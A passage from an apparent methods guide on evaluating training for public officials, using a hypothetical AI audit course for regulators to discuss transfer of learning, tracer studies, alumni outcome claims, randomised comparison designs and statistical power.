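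Changes at work were rarer still. The researchers asked how often participants did specific things, such as praising a team member's work. Foundation participants improved on 7 of the 27 practices in their survey (26%), Practitioner participants on 3 of 29 (10%), and Senior Practitioner participants on 1 of 20 (5%). With 20 tests, one improvement could easily occur by chance, although the Senior Practitioner sample was also small enough to miss real effects. Yet Senior Practitioner participants were the most satisfied of the three groups, with about three quarters rating their course at least eight out of ten. The study compared the same people before and after training, without a control group, and most had volunteered, so some might have improved anyway.

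The summary *Evaluation Report of the Foundation, Practitioner and Senior Practitioner Line Management Training* (2026) also reports that participants' agreement that the learning outcomes had been met did not correlate with measured learning or with changed practice. Confidence was a poor guide to knowledge even before the courses. Of those starting the Practitioner course, 61% said they had the skills and knowledge to be an excellent line manager, but the average quiz score was under half marks.

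Self-ratings can also fall when people learn. Before the course, an official who thinks an audit only means checking a model's accuracy may rate her ability to do one at four out of five. Afterwards, she may lower her rating to three because she has learned that an audit also covers the data, the records and the effects on different groups.

### Does one level predict the next?

The main criticism of the Kirkpatrick levels is that people assume each level leads to the next. They reason that participants who liked a course probably learned from it, and that those who learned will probably work differently, so measuring the lower levels seems enough.

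George Alliger and colleagues tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (1997) by pooling correlations from earlier studies. A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. People's enjoyment of a course had a correlation of 0.02 with their knowledge at the end of it and 0.07 with transfer, which is the use at work of what they learned. Their ratings of the course's usefulness had somewhat higher correlations, 0.26 with knowledge and 0.18 with transfer. Knowledge at the end of the course had a correlation of only 0.11 with transfer, so it can account for about 1% of the differences in transfer (0.11 squared).

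Participants' answers to a question about usefulness predicted transfer slightly better than a test did, though the correlation was still weak at 0.18. A plausible explanation is that participants know things about their workplace that a test can't measure, such as whether they will have a reason to use the material. "Will you use this, and in which inspection?" is therefore a good question for the last day, although the answer doesn't measure what somebody has learned. Demonstrations of skill during training also had a correlation of 0.18 with transfer, which is a modest argument for using realistic cases rather than quizzes.

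A low correlation between test scores and later behaviour doesn't prove that a course failed to change behaviour. Correlations depend on differences between individuals, and a course can change everybody's work without creating such differences. If all 48 officials learned to find the same seven faults, their scores would be identical and couldn't be correlated with later behaviour, even if the course was the only reason they now asked lenders for audits. Unreliable tests and vague questions about behaviour also push correlations towards zero. The 1997 figures therefore show that an evaluator can't infer changed work from a test score, but they don't show that learning is useless.

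In *Transfer of Training* (2010), a meta-analysis of 89 studies, Brian Blume and colleagues found that transfer had a correlation of 0.37 with participants' cognitive ability and 0.31 with support from their supervisor. Motivation and the working environment mattered more for open skills, where people must decide for themselves how to apply what they know, than for closed skills such as operating a piece of software. Auditing an AI system is mostly an open skill, since no two lenders' models or records are alike, and this makes support from the head of supervision important. Correlations were also higher when the same person reported both the predictor and the transfer at the same time. An official who has just written that her manager is supportive may be inclined to say that she has used the course, so the evaluator should get the two answers from different people or at different times.

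Elwood Holton went further in *The Flawed Four-Level Evaluation Model* (1996). He argued that the levels are only a list of outcomes, with no account of what causes them, and that they leave out things like motivation and conditions at work. Kirkpatrick replied that he didn't mind whether people called his work a model, as long as it helped trainers to evaluate. Defenders can add that a list of outcomes needn't claim that one causes the next, and that weak correlations between levels are a reason to measure all four. The later addition of required drivers also answers part of Holton's complaint. Schuster and Steenmans similarly suggest using the levels to decide what to measure, and a separate framework to work out why people who learned something didn't act on it. That framework divides the causes of behaviour into capability, opportunity and motivation.

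That is a good defence of evaluators who measure all four levels, but few do. The World Bank's evaluators examined completion reports for 38 projects that included a lot of training. Thirty-five reported the number of people trained, ten reported changes in performance, and six reported anything about learning. The World Bank Institute had once tested participants before and after its courses but had largely stopped by the time of the evaluation, though it still collected satisfaction scores from every course.

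### Why trained officials don't change their work

The World Bank's 2008 evaluation found that most training produced learning, but only about half changed work or capacity. The evaluation is still useful because the evaluators tried to follow training from the classroom to the institution. They surveyed 548 former participants in Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Mexico, Nigeria and Tunisia. For the field studies, they examined 37 training programmes and interviewed participants, supervisors, policymakers and Bank staff. Twenty-nine of the programmes were part of larger Bank-financed projects, and the World Bank Institute ran the other eight.

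The evidence for learning is weaker than it sounds. Few programmes had tested anybody, so the evaluators often inferred learning from interviews or from changes at work that matched the course content. The Institute's own tests gave less encouraging results. Across 45 courses, the average score rose from 42.6% to 53.0%, and 22% of the courses showed no statistically significant gain.

The figure of about one half is based on both the survey and the field studies. In the survey, 60% of participants in project training and 50% of the Institute's participants reported substantial improvements in important parts of their work. Many others reported smaller changes, but fewer than one in six of them could give an example when interviewers asked. An evaluator of an AI course should also ask for examples. In the field studies, evaluators rated changed work as "good" in 15 of the 25 programmes they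 could rate, and effects on the institution as "good" in 11 of 21. The remaining programmes had too little evidence or were too recent to rate. If none of those had succeeded, the shares would fall to 41% and 30% of all 37 programmes.

The Bank's management objected that only 23% of the people approached had answered the survey, and only 11% in Mexico. This is a serious weakness and may make the results look better than they were, since people who got nothing out of a course have little reason to answer questions about it. Management also thought it unrealistic to expect every event to change people's work, because some are meant only to inform officials about policy options. A committee of the Bank's board acknowledged the problems with the method but thought the findings matched its members' experience. Some members considered one half a very good result, though nobody had a benchmark to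 judge it against.

The evaluators gave three reasons why learning did not lead to changed work: irrelevant content, a lack of resources or incentives, and some participants not understanding how to apply what they had learned. Irrelevance was the most common problem among survey participants who reported less than a substantial effect. Around half (44% for projects and 57% for the Institute) said they had gained knowledge or skills that weren't very relevant to important parts of their work. Fewer than one in ten said they had learned nothing significant.

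A relevant course can be useless if it comes too early. In Burkina Faso, a project trained the government's human resources managers to evaluate staff performance long before the government decided to introduce performance-based evaluation. The managers might have passed any test on the last day and still had no occasion to use what they knew six months later. Similarly, a regulator may send inspectors on an AI audit course two years before parliament gives it the power to demand audits, and by then the inspectors may have forgotten the method or moved to other jobs. The organisers could wait until the law has a start date, or offer a refresher when it comes into force.

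Two courses in one project in Bangladesh show how much conditions at work can matter. One taught the Tariff Commission to analyse trade policy. The course was heavy on theory, the commission's leadership kept changing and had little commitment to reform, and staff didn't know how long they would stay. The evaluators rated its effect on work as poor. The other course taught staff of the National Board of Revenue to use customs software, with plenty of practical exercises and two years of technical help in the office afterwards. It got a good rating. The evaluators acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because learning to use software is simpler than learning to analyse trade policy. An AI audit course is more like the Tariff Commission's course.

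The evaluators analysed their survey and found that support from managers and colleagues was the strongest predictor of success. This support is often missing even when the course design requires it. On the British Foundation and Practitioner courses, participants' own managers were supposed to discuss goals with them, check their progress and confirm at the end that their behaviour had changed. Around six in ten participants said their manager had not been involved at all.

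Evaluators can measure these conditions by asking participants a few questions. The electronics company Motorola asked people on its courses whether their managers knew what they had been taught, whether they could use the procedures in their job, and whether their colleagues would help if they got stuck. The answers predicted a course's success better than ratings of its content or participants' assessments of their own learning. For the AI audit course, the organisers could put the same questions to officials on the last day and then ask each head of supervision which inspection the two officials will work on next. A regulator whose head of supervision can't name one is unlikely to have many results to report at month 6.

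### What official records can add

Rigorous studies of training for civil servants are scarce, and many measure nothing beyond skills. Alma Economics' *Effective Professional Development Design in a Civil Service Context* (2025), a systematic review for the British government, looked for studies from OECD countries that had a comparison group and covered the civil service or similar jobs outside it. It found 27 studies, 20 of them independent of each other. Most found positive effects, most often on skills, which were also the outcome researchers measured most. Participants were typically operational staff, such as probation officers and call centre workers, and most were in North America.

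The studies were too different for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so they counted how many found an effect in each direction. Such a count shows that training often has some effect, but it can't show how large. Every study with a statistically significant result combined several methods, such as instruction, practice and feedback. That fits the advice to use practical exercises, although the reviewers warn that the evidence is too limited and too poorly reported to identify the best design. They also call for better measures of performance at work. A sponsor can't use these findings to estimate how often a trained regulator changes a rule.

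Personnel records may be an inexpensive way to measure such effects, since every department already keeps them. Schuster's 2026 study, *Evaluating Management and Leadership Training Effectiveness through Workforce Records*, examined whether evaluators could use British records to see if trained managers won more promotions, got better performance ratings or took less sick leave, and if their teams did better too. The researchers planned to estimate these effects for the three line management courses but couldn't get data from enough departments in time, so the study assesses feasibility and doesn't estimate what the courses achieved.

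Schuster concludes that the method could work for large programmes. He assumes an effect of only 0.05 standard deviations because many other things influence a career. To detect it, an evaluator would need records for about 1,000 trained managers and 1,000 similar untrained managers, covering at least a year before the course and two years after it. He advises against trying unless earlier surveys have shown that managers changed what they do, since a course that doesn't change their behaviour is unlikely to affect their promotions.

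Matching training records to payroll is hard in the British civil service because staff have no common number. The training records contain names and email addresses that people typed in by hand, so the matching has to be done one department at a time. Each department must also complete a data protection assessment and sign an agreement. A manager who leaves for a better job in another ministry appears in the records only as having left. The work is easier in Brazil, where the federal government has linked all its employees' training to their personnel files since 2006.

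A course for 48 officials will never reach such numbers, and promotions would be the wrong outcome to measure, since an inspector can rise quickly at a regulator that never audits an AI system. The regulator's case records are a more direct measure of what the course is meant to change. Suppose that inspectors at Regulator A examined 20 lenders with AI systems in the year before the course and asked two of them for test results, and that in the year after it they asked 11 out of 20. The records would document a change in the regulator's work without relying on anyone's memory or self-esteem. The course is a more likely cause if the two trained inspectors made all the new requests than if their colleagues also began asking, though the colleagues may have learned to do so from them. Separating the effect of the course from that of a new law or a new director requires a comparison group.

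Inspectors who know that someone is counting their requests can send more of them without reading the replies. The evaluator should therefore also read a sample of the files to see whether inspectors used what the lenders sent, for example by questioning an error rate or ordering a new test. An official who did this with an invented report in class and now does it with a real one at work has transferred what she learned.

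Trainers can use the same records to improve a course while it is still running. When Bangladesh introduced new rules for public procurement, a unit in the planning ministry monitored how officials applied them. It used the results to revise the training and to send help to former participants who had trouble with the rules.

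## Following participants after the course with tracer studies

A regulator's case records cannot be used to follow an official who moves to another job, and they rarely show who argued for a new rule. Evaluators fill these gaps with a tracer study, a survey or records search conducted months or years after a course to locate former participants and learn what they have done since.

Some European countries have run tracer studies of their graduates since the 1980s, mainly to learn whether the graduates found suitable work. *Carrying Out Tracer Studies* (Schomburg, 2016), a guide published by two EU agencies and the International Labour Office, recommends surveying everyone who finished in the same year, about one to two years afterwards. Schomburg names low response rates and high costs as the main problems. His standard questions cover the search for a first job, income, type of contract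 and how well the work matches the studies. An official on a five-day course already has a job, so the organisers can use Schomburg's procedures but need different questions.

### Contact details, timing and questions

A tracer study starts at enrolment, when officials still have a reason to fill in a form. The organisers of the AI audit course would ask each of the 48 officials for a personal email address and phone number, because a work address usually stops working when its owner leaves. They would also ask for a link to any public career profile and the name of a colleague who is likely to know where the official goes next. The consent form should cover three surveys, a search of public records and a conversation with the official's manager, and state how long the organisers will keep the data. With only 48 people, they would survey everyone rather than draw a sample.

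Surveys at about 6, 18 and 36 months suit this course. At month 6, most officials are still in the same post and can remember which parts of the course they have used. Months 18 and 36 match the dates in the decision log, so the organisers can compare what officials report with what the documents show. According to Schomburg, Morocco's vocational training department has a similar system. It surveys graduates nine months after they finish and occasionally studies how a group has fared over three years.

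Officials can answer yes to "Has the course influenced policy at your institution?" without having a specific example in mind, so it is better to ask for four things that someone else can check.

| What to ask for | Possible wording | An answer the evaluator can use |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision | "Since the course, has your institution decided anything about AI audits? Who decided, and when?" | "The board amended the inspection manual on 4 March." |
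| The participant's part in it | "What did you do yourself, and who else worked on it?" | "I drafted two pages. The legal department rewrote one of them." |
| A document | "Which document shows this, and where can we find it?" | A dated draft on the official file |
| A second witness | "Who else saw you do this and did not attend the course?" | The head of the legal department, with a phone number |

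The form should make "no decision" as easy to enter as a success. Organisers are most likely to skip the second witness, since it means another round of calls. A University of Antwerp study of the university's development institute partly met this requirement by surveying graduates' employers as well as 291 graduates. A witness can confirm that an official wrote a draft, but it is harder to establish whether the draft changed the decision, and doing so requires a separate investigation.

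For officials who don't answer, the evaluator can search staff directories, career profiles, official gazettes, board minutes and consultation papers. These usually show where an official works, and occasionally that she presented a paper or signed an order. They can't show whether she used what she learned on the course, and finding nothing means little, because junior officials seldom sign anything. The decision log covers all 24 regulators whether or not their officials reply, so the organisers will still know which regulators adopted the audit requirement, but not who worked on it.

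### What a headline of 60% can mean

Suppose that 30 of the 48 officials answer the survey and 18 of them report having used the course at work. The organisers will probably announce that 60% of participants use what they learned, but that figure covers only the people who replied. The share among all 48 could be anywhere from 37.5% (18 of 48), if none of the 18 officials who did not reply used the course, to 75% (36 of 48), if all of them did.

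The gap between those two bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 37.5 percentage points. A course with 4,800 participants and the same response rate would have the same gap.

Neither extreme is likely, and the only way to narrow the range is to find more of the missing people. Suppose the organisers phone all 18 and reach ten, of whom three have used the course. They now know of 21 users among 40 officials, so the share among all 48 must lie between 44% (21 out of 48) and 60% (29 out of 48), which makes the original headline figure the best case. Only 30% of the people reached by phone had used the course, compared with 60% of those who answered at once. If the eight officials still missing are like the ten reached by phone, the share for the whole course is about 49%.

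The organisers should also count replies by regulator. Each regulator sent two officials, so 30 replies could come from all 24 regulators or from as few as 15, which would leave nine with no reply.

Some programmes report a margin of error instead, which can be misleading. Australia Awards Indonesia, which runs Australian government scholarships for Indonesians, surveyed 537 alumni in 2022, got answers from 62% and reported a 4% margin of error. Such a margin accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but these respondents decided for themselves whether to answer. With 38% of alumni missing, the bounds for any yes-or-no question are 38 percentage points apart.

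### Job changes, flattering memories and favourite alumni

Job changes make people harder to find and their answers harder to interpret. An inspector who has joined a bank may truthfully report that she uses the course every week, but she now uses it to get the bank through audits. The evaluator should ask separately what she did at the regulator before leaving and what she does now. The Australia Awards Global Tracer Facility's *Year 5 Global Tracer Survey Instrument* includes a useful question on whether alumni have changed jobs in the past five years, with answers that distinguish a new job with the same employer from a change of employer. For the AI audit course, the evaluator should note in the log when a regulator has lost both trained officials by month 18, especially if it adopts the requirement after they have gone.

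The bounds are also only right if every answer is accurate, and officials may overstate their own part when they recall it. If six of the 18 officials who reported using the course can't describe an occasion when asked, the confirmed users fall to 12. The lower bound drops from 37.5% to 25%, and the upper bound from 75% to 62.5%. An official may also credit the course with something she already knew, or describe a colleague's draft as "ours". She may do this without lying, because she liked the course, the organisers are asking, and it was a year and a half ago. Asking for a document before asking for an opinion helps somewhat, because she has to look up what happened.

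Organisers can distort the results by chasing replies from the alumni they expect to have done well. Suppose they phone only six of the 18 missing officials, chosen because organisers have already heard about their successes. All six report using the course, so the reported rate rises from 60% to 67% (24 out of 36), even though no official has done anything different. The bounds, now 50% and 75%, are still valid as long as all 48 officials stay in the total. To avoid this distortion, organisers should send everyone the same number of reminders in the same order and publish how many people answered after each.

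Stories about outstanding alumni have a similar effect. The Association of Commonwealth Universities' *Tracking international scholarship outcomes* warns that an early focus on impact encourages programmes to champion prime ministers and Nobel laureates, who are hardly typical scholarship holders. The equivalent for an AI course is the one participant who now chairs a national AI committee. The report should include her, along with the number of participants the organisers know nothing about.

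### Two scholarship programmes that followed their alumni

Some of the best-documented tracer studies are of government scholarships. These scholarships pay for whole degrees, so the results are little evidence of what a five-day course can achieve, but the studies show how difficult follow-up is even for well-funded organisations.

Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, commissioned an online survey of people from 114 countries who had studied in Australia on its scholarships and fellowships. DFAT's *Australia Awards Alumni Global Tracer Survey 2022* reports that 5,116 alumni answered, a response rate of 24%. ACER, the research organisation that ran the survey, announced that more than 75% of alumni had been able to contribute to national, regional or global development after returning home. If 75% of respondents said so, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 18% to 94%. It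 is also much easier for alumni to say they contributed to development than to name a decision they influenced.

DFAT's 2023 survey had a response rate of 61.5%, with 1,388 replies, but it went only to alumni who had already answered a survey in 2019. People who answer once are more likely to answer again, so the 61.5% measures how well DFAT kept in touch with willing respondents and can't be compared with the 24%.

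The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission awards British government scholarships to people from other Commonwealth countries. Its older surveys included some scholars who had finished a year or two earlier and others who had finished 40 or 50 years earlier. Since 2016 the Commission has surveyed scholars before they start and then every two years until ten years after they finish. It also surveys a comparison group of applicants who reached the final stage but didn't get a scholarship.

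The Commonwealth Scholarship Commission's *CSC Contribution Analysis Report* (2024) lists 1,901 survey responses from scholars at year two and 582 at year ten. The comparison group was much harder to keep, with 919 people at the start, 147 at year two and 22 at year four. Some of the 919 may not have been due for a later survey yet, but the commission also had to obtain their consent again for every round, and it had given them nothing.

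At year two, 58% of scholars reported having had an impact on policy, compared with 46% of the comparison group. The difference is statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. The commission nevertheless calls the association weak, because it scored 0.059 on a measure (Cramér's V) that runs from 0 to 1. The score is low partly because the groups differed so much in size, but with equal groups the same 12-point difference would still score only about 0.12. A more serious problem is that the commission tested five kinds of impact and found no significant difference in the other four (social, civic, economic and environmental) at year two, or in any of the five at year four, when the comparison group was tiny. All the answers are also self-reported, and scholars may be more inclined than unsuccessful applicants to describe their work as having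 an impact.

The commission also asked for examples, and had 2,766 to analyse from 5,711 alumni questionnaires. About 29% of the examples mentioned policy. One alumnus, Banduga Ismail, worked with UNESCO on Uganda's National Teacher Policy, which the cabinet approved in 2019. An evaluator could look up that decision and its date, then ask someone at the education ministry what Ismail contributed, but few tracer studies do this. In 2022 the Treasury rated the commission's evidence at level 2 out of 5, while accepting that scholarship programmes would find level 3 hard to reach.

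*Skills, Networks, and Development Impact* (Harrison, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis for the commission. It found positive trends in national and international impact among alumni, relative to the comparison group, but broadly similar trends in the two groups' reports of impact at the institutional level. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a regulator by training its staff, although the small comparison group could also explain the lack of a difference. The scholarships include some short development training alongside the degree. This training is the part most like an AI governance course, but there was too little data to link it to anything alumni did later.

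### What AI policy fellowships publish about their alumni

Organisations that train people for careers in AI policy mostly report where their alumni work. This is easy to find out, since many people publish their job titles, and it is a sensible measure for a programme meant to bring technical experts into government.

The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, usually for one or two years. Nearly all fellows find a host organisation. More than 90% of alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, according to the fellowship's own text in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The text doesn't include the total number of alumni or how long they stayed in those roles. "Policy and government" may also include think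 tanks, which can't adopt rules.

TechCongress's figures show how much the definition matters. Its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 fellows it had placed in Congress by the end of 2025, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. Elsewhere, TechCongress says that two thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or on social impact. Both figures can be correct, but a funder comparing TechCongress with Horizon would need to know which one matches Horizon's definition, and probably neither does.

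BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety and governance for far more people. It has more than 6,000 alumni, and 25% of graduates report finding "impactful roles" within six months, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its website. Interpreting that figure requires knowing who decided which roles were impactful, how many graduates answered, and how many were already applying for such jobs when they enrolled. BlueDot's figures on the courses themselves are more precise. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reported that 50% of participants completed a project and that 56% of the submitted projects were of high quality, so about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project. It also reported that attendance had fallen. These figures are useful for improving a course, but they don't show what participants did afterward.

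GovAI, a research organisation that also runs fellowships, names organisations its alumni have founded, including Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for AI companies. Founding an organisation is easy to verify and may matter more than any job an alumnus takes, but a company like Trajectory Labs could do excellent work without changing what a public body decides.

A post gives someone the opportunity to influence a decision, but they may not get to use it. A technologist in a senator's office may spend a year on a bill that never reaches a vote, or may work on something other than AI. Horizon's fellows work under the direction of their hosts, who choose their tasks. Even a fellow who drafts a successful amendment may have done what any competent person in the same post would have done. To link a post to a policy outcome, the evaluator has to ask a fellow the same four questions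 they would ask an official: which decision they worked on, what part they played, what document shows it and who can confirm it.

TechCongress has a few cases that could help answer those questions. In 2020 it ran a one-time fellowship to help Congress with its digital needs during the pandemic, and Congress created the House Digital Service "as a result", according to Georgetown University's biography of TechCongress's founder. Because this was a specific decision by a specific body, an evaluator could look for committee papers that mention the fellows and ask House officials whether they had planned such an office anyway. Another former fellow, who worked for the Speaker of the House, counts $7 billion for internet access among her accomplishments and recalls that she "got to be in the room". Many other people would have worked on funding that large, so an evaluator would need an account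 of what she wrote or changed to tell what her presence added.

### Comparing participants with unsuccessful applicants

Placement figures are also weak evidence because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and many would have found policy jobs without it. The placement rate among unsuccessful applicants can give a rough estimate of how many.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares fellows with finalists who didn't get a place in four American public service fellowships, none of which specialises in AI. The researchers followed 2,141 people from 17 cohorts using a commercial database of public career profiles, so they didn't need survey responses. They compared how government employment changed in each group from before the fellowship to after it, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups.

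Taking part raised the chance of working in government in the first year afterwards by 30 percentage points, compared with the unsuccessful finalists. The gap shrank over time but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. This is good evidence that a fellowship can change a career. Yet 57% of the unsuccessful finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards. If Horizon's finalists are similar, more than half of them would have worked in government without a fellowship, and much of the 90% would not be due to the programme. Horizon could check this with its own records.

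Even among finalists, selectors presumably choose the people they think most likely to succeed, so fellows might have done better even without the fellowship. Comparing changes over time doesn't fully solve this, because a selector may spot someone whose career is just turning towards government. The best comparison is with applicants who fell just below the cut-off. If a panel ranks its applicants and takes the top 15, the people ranked 15th and 16th may be separated by half a point that a different interviewer would have reversed. A large difference between their later careers is more likely to come from the fellowship than a difference between the 1st and the 60th. This works only if the panel sticks to its ranking and keeps the scores. It also measures the benefit only for applicants near the cut-off, and the strongest candidates may gain more or less.

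Small cohorts are the main obstacle. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort. Suppose an evaluator compares the last five applicants to get a place with the first five to miss out, and finds that four of the fellows and two of the others work in government three years later. Even if the fellowship made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 40 percentage points or more in the fellows' favour about one time in four. Pooling 16 similar cohorts would give 80 people on each side, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 22 points, and therefore an effect on careers as large as the one Linos and colleagues found. An effect on policy decisions is likely to be smaller, and 16 cohorts can take more than a decade to accumulate.

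A programme that plans to make this comparison has to prepare before it selects anyone. It should ask for consent and contact details on the application form, since unsuccessful applicants won't fill in an enrolment form. It should also look up both groups in the same public records, because the Commonwealth commission's experience suggests that few unsuccessful applicants will keep answering surveys. If there are more well-qualified applicants than places, drawing lots among them would improve the comparison further.

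For the AI audit course, the regulators themselves are the applicants. If 36 had applied for the 24 places, the organisers could start a decision log for all 36 and compare the last few regulators they admitted with the first few they refused. The groups would be very small, but the organisers would be comparing decisions instead of job titles. They could find most of the evidence in official documents without asking anyone to remember the course.

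## Setting up a comparison group

A comparison around a cut-off uses only the few regulators close to it. Organisers who plan the comparison before they hand out places can include every regulator that applies and choose at random which ones attend. The only change to the decision log is an extra column that records each regulator's group.

### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

The strongest design is a lottery. If 36 regulators apply for 24 places, the organisers enter all 36 in the log, draw 24 names, and follow both groups until month 36. A regulator with a keen director then has the same chance of a place as any other. It helps to hold separate draws for regulators with and without a draft, so that chance can't put all the drafts in one group. Lotteries can include senior officials too. *AI Education as State Capacity* describes an experiment that randomly assigned elite bureaucrats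 in Pakistan to AI workshops.

A lottery works only if the organisers respect the draw and follow both groups equally well. It fails if a minister gets a favoured regulator moved from one list to the other, or if the organisers obtain documents from nearly all the winners but only half the losers. Winners that don't attend still count as winners in the analysis, as in the Evaluation Task Force's trial.

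Sponsors who won't refuse anyone can train everybody and randomise who goes first. *The Rise of Experimental Government* (Cross-Government Trial Advice Panel, 2018) describes how the British housing ministry did this with 527 people who spoke very little English. One group received classes and conversation clubs during the trial, and the control group received the same support after it ended. Start dates can also be randomised for institutions. In *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings*, Williamson, Barker and colleagues (2019) gave six health policy agencies in Sydney a year-long programme on using research. They randomly assigned two agencies to start in each of three successive half-years, and measured all six every six months. Every agency they invited agreed to take part.

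This design assumes that waiting for the course doesn't change what a regulator does. But a regulator with a place in month 18 may put off writing its audit procedure until its officials have taken the course. The course would then appear to speed up adoption when the wait had actually slowed it among the regulators on the waiting list. If their drafts stall just after the draw, this may be happening.

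The wait also has to be longer than the decision takes. The Evaluation Task Force's control group waited from July to November, long enough to measure confidence but far too short for an audit requirement. Williamson and colleagues developed a way to score the use of research in policy documents, but such documents can take over a year to write, so the scores couldn't reliably show change during the trial. For the AI audit course, the second group would have to wait at least 18 months. Once its officials have attended, the organisers no longer have a comparison group for month 36.

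If the training places have already been filled, an evaluator can match each trained regulator with an untrained one of similar size, in the same sector, with the same legal powers and the same position at month 0. With hundreds of cases, evaluators often estimate each case's probability of taking part and match on that, which is called propensity score matching. The housing ministry used it to evaluate a programme for families with complex needs. Twenty-four regulators are too few to estimate that probability well, so pairing them by hand is more sensible.

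Matching assumes that the evaluator has listed every characteristic that affects both which regulators attend the training and which adopt the policy. This is hard to believe, because two regulators may look identical on paper when only one has a director who worries about AI and therefore sends officials on courses. Evaluators can check this by comparing the groups on a decision that the course couldn't have influenced, such as whether they adopted a cybersecurity procedure the year before. If the trained regulators were well ahead on that too, the groups differ in a way that the matching didn't account for.

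The weakest of the four designs compares how much trained and untrained regulators changed. Suppose trained regulators asked for test results in 10% of their inspections of lenders before the course and 40% afterwards, while untrained ones went from 5% to 15%. The increases are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the evaluator credits the course with the 20-point difference. As in the study of American public service fellowships, this comparison removes fixed differences between the groups. But it assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the course, which is doubtful if the trained regulators' rate was already rising faster in earlier years.

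This design adds nothing when the outcome is the audit requirement itself. No regulator has the requirement at month 0, so subtracting the starting values still leaves a comparison of regulators that chose to attend with regulators that didn't. The design suits things regulators do repeatedly, and works better combined with matching.

It also needs several years of earlier records. Evaluators who start late may struggle to find these because they have to rely on whatever participants recorded at the time. For example, the housing ministry launched its Local Digital programme for English councils in 2018 and commissioned an evaluation in April 2023, according to MHCLG's *Local Digital programme evaluation* (2026).

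### Counting regulators instead of officials

Each of the 24 regulators can make only one decision about the audit requirement, so an evaluator who counted officials instead of regulators would record a single vote by Regulator A's board as two successes.

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, includes a correction for this, which multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per institution. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how similar results are within an institution, from 0 (no more alike than results from different institutions) to 1 (identical). Two officials from the same regulator share the same institutional decision, so the ICC is 1, the variance doubles, and the 48 officials count as 24 independent observations.

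Drawing lots among officials would be even worse. If one of two officials from each regulator attended and the other waited, both groups would contain the same regulators and therefore the same decisions, so the difference between them would be zero even if the course had persuaded every board.

In *Strengthening State Capacity Through Evidence-Based Performance Diagnostics*, Augsburg and colleagues (2025) instead randomly chose which directorates in Ghana's civil service would receive an extra module on management. Azulai, Rasul and colleagues, also in Ghana, varied whether officials trained individually or with their whole unit. That comparison is useful for organisers deciding how many people to invite from each regulator.

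### When colleagues share what they learned

Organisers hope that trained inspectors will teach their colleagues, but this weakens the comparison if those colleagues are in the control group. Putting the whole regulator in the trained group avoids the problem, and J-PAL recommends assigning whole groups for that reason. The Evaluation Task Force drew lots within departments, so some people in the control group worked alongside people who had taken the course. Over a few weeks this probably had little effect on anyone's confidence in teaching, but it would have ruined a comparison of departments' decisions.

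Trained officials can also share course material with regulators in the waiting group. Suppose an official sends the course's model audit procedure to a friend at a waiting regulator, and that regulator's board adopts it. The course has now influenced two regulators, but the gap between the groups has shrunk. If all 12 trained regulators and three of the 12 waiting regulators have used the material, the difference in exposure is 75 percentage points instead of 100. Under J-PAL's formula, the smallest detectable effect then grows by a third. If the difference in exposure falls to 50 points, the evaluator needs four times as many regulators as at 100 points to detect the same effect.

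Contact between the groups can also exaggerate an effect. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (2020) cites research by Crépon and colleagues, which found that most of the benefit of job training programmes in France came from shifting a fixed number of jobs from other people to trainees. Similarly, a trained regulator might hire away the only AI specialist at a regulator still waiting for training. The first regulator would then be more likely to adopt the requirement and the second less likely, although their total expertise hadn't changed.

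Evaluators can measure sharing by drawing lots twice. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes an experiment on bullying in New Jersey, in which researchers asked pupils whom they spent time with, drew lots among schools, and then drew lots among eligible pupils within the schools. This let them look for effects on pupils who hadn't taken part but whose friends had. The organisers of the audit course could draw lots among regulators, then choose two inspectors by lot from a longer list at each one selected. If untrained inspectors at the trained regulators also begin asking lenders for test results, and inspectors at the waiting regulators don't, the untrained inspectors probably learned to do so from their colleagues. A simpler precaution is to ask every waiting regulator at month 18 whether anyone there has seen the course material.

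### The smallest difference the organisers could detect

Before drawing lots, the organisers should calculate how large an effect would have to be for them to notice it. For two groups of equal size, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of regulators in each group and p is the share that would adopt the requirement without the course. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance. The multiplier of 2.8, which Jakiela uses in *Power Calculations*, is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

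Suppose the organisers have 12 of the 24 regulators attend now and the other 12 wait 18 months, and that 20% would adopt the requirement without the course. The smallest effect this comparison could reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 12), or about 0.46. The course would have to raise adoption by 46 percentage points, from 20% to 66%.

| Regulators in each group | Smallest detectable difference, if 20% would adopt anyway |
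|---|---|
| 12 | 46 points |
| 24 | 32 points |
| 48 | 23 points |
| 100 | 16 points |
| 250 | 10 points |

Detecting an effect of 10 percentage points therefore requires about 500 regulators in total. A course that led one regulator in ten to adopt a rule it would otherwise have ignored might be well worth the money, but no evaluation of a single course could detect that effect.

The formula is rough for small groups. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*, from a network of governance researchers, describes such formulas as back-of-the-envelope tools whose assumptions can be wrong. With 12 regulators in each group, if half would adopt anyway, the formula gives a detectable difference of 57 points, which would require 107% of the trained regulators to adopt. If 20% would adopt anyway, the formula is too optimistic. An exact test would detect a rise from 20% to 66% only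 about half the time, and an 80% chance of detection requires a rise of about 60 points.

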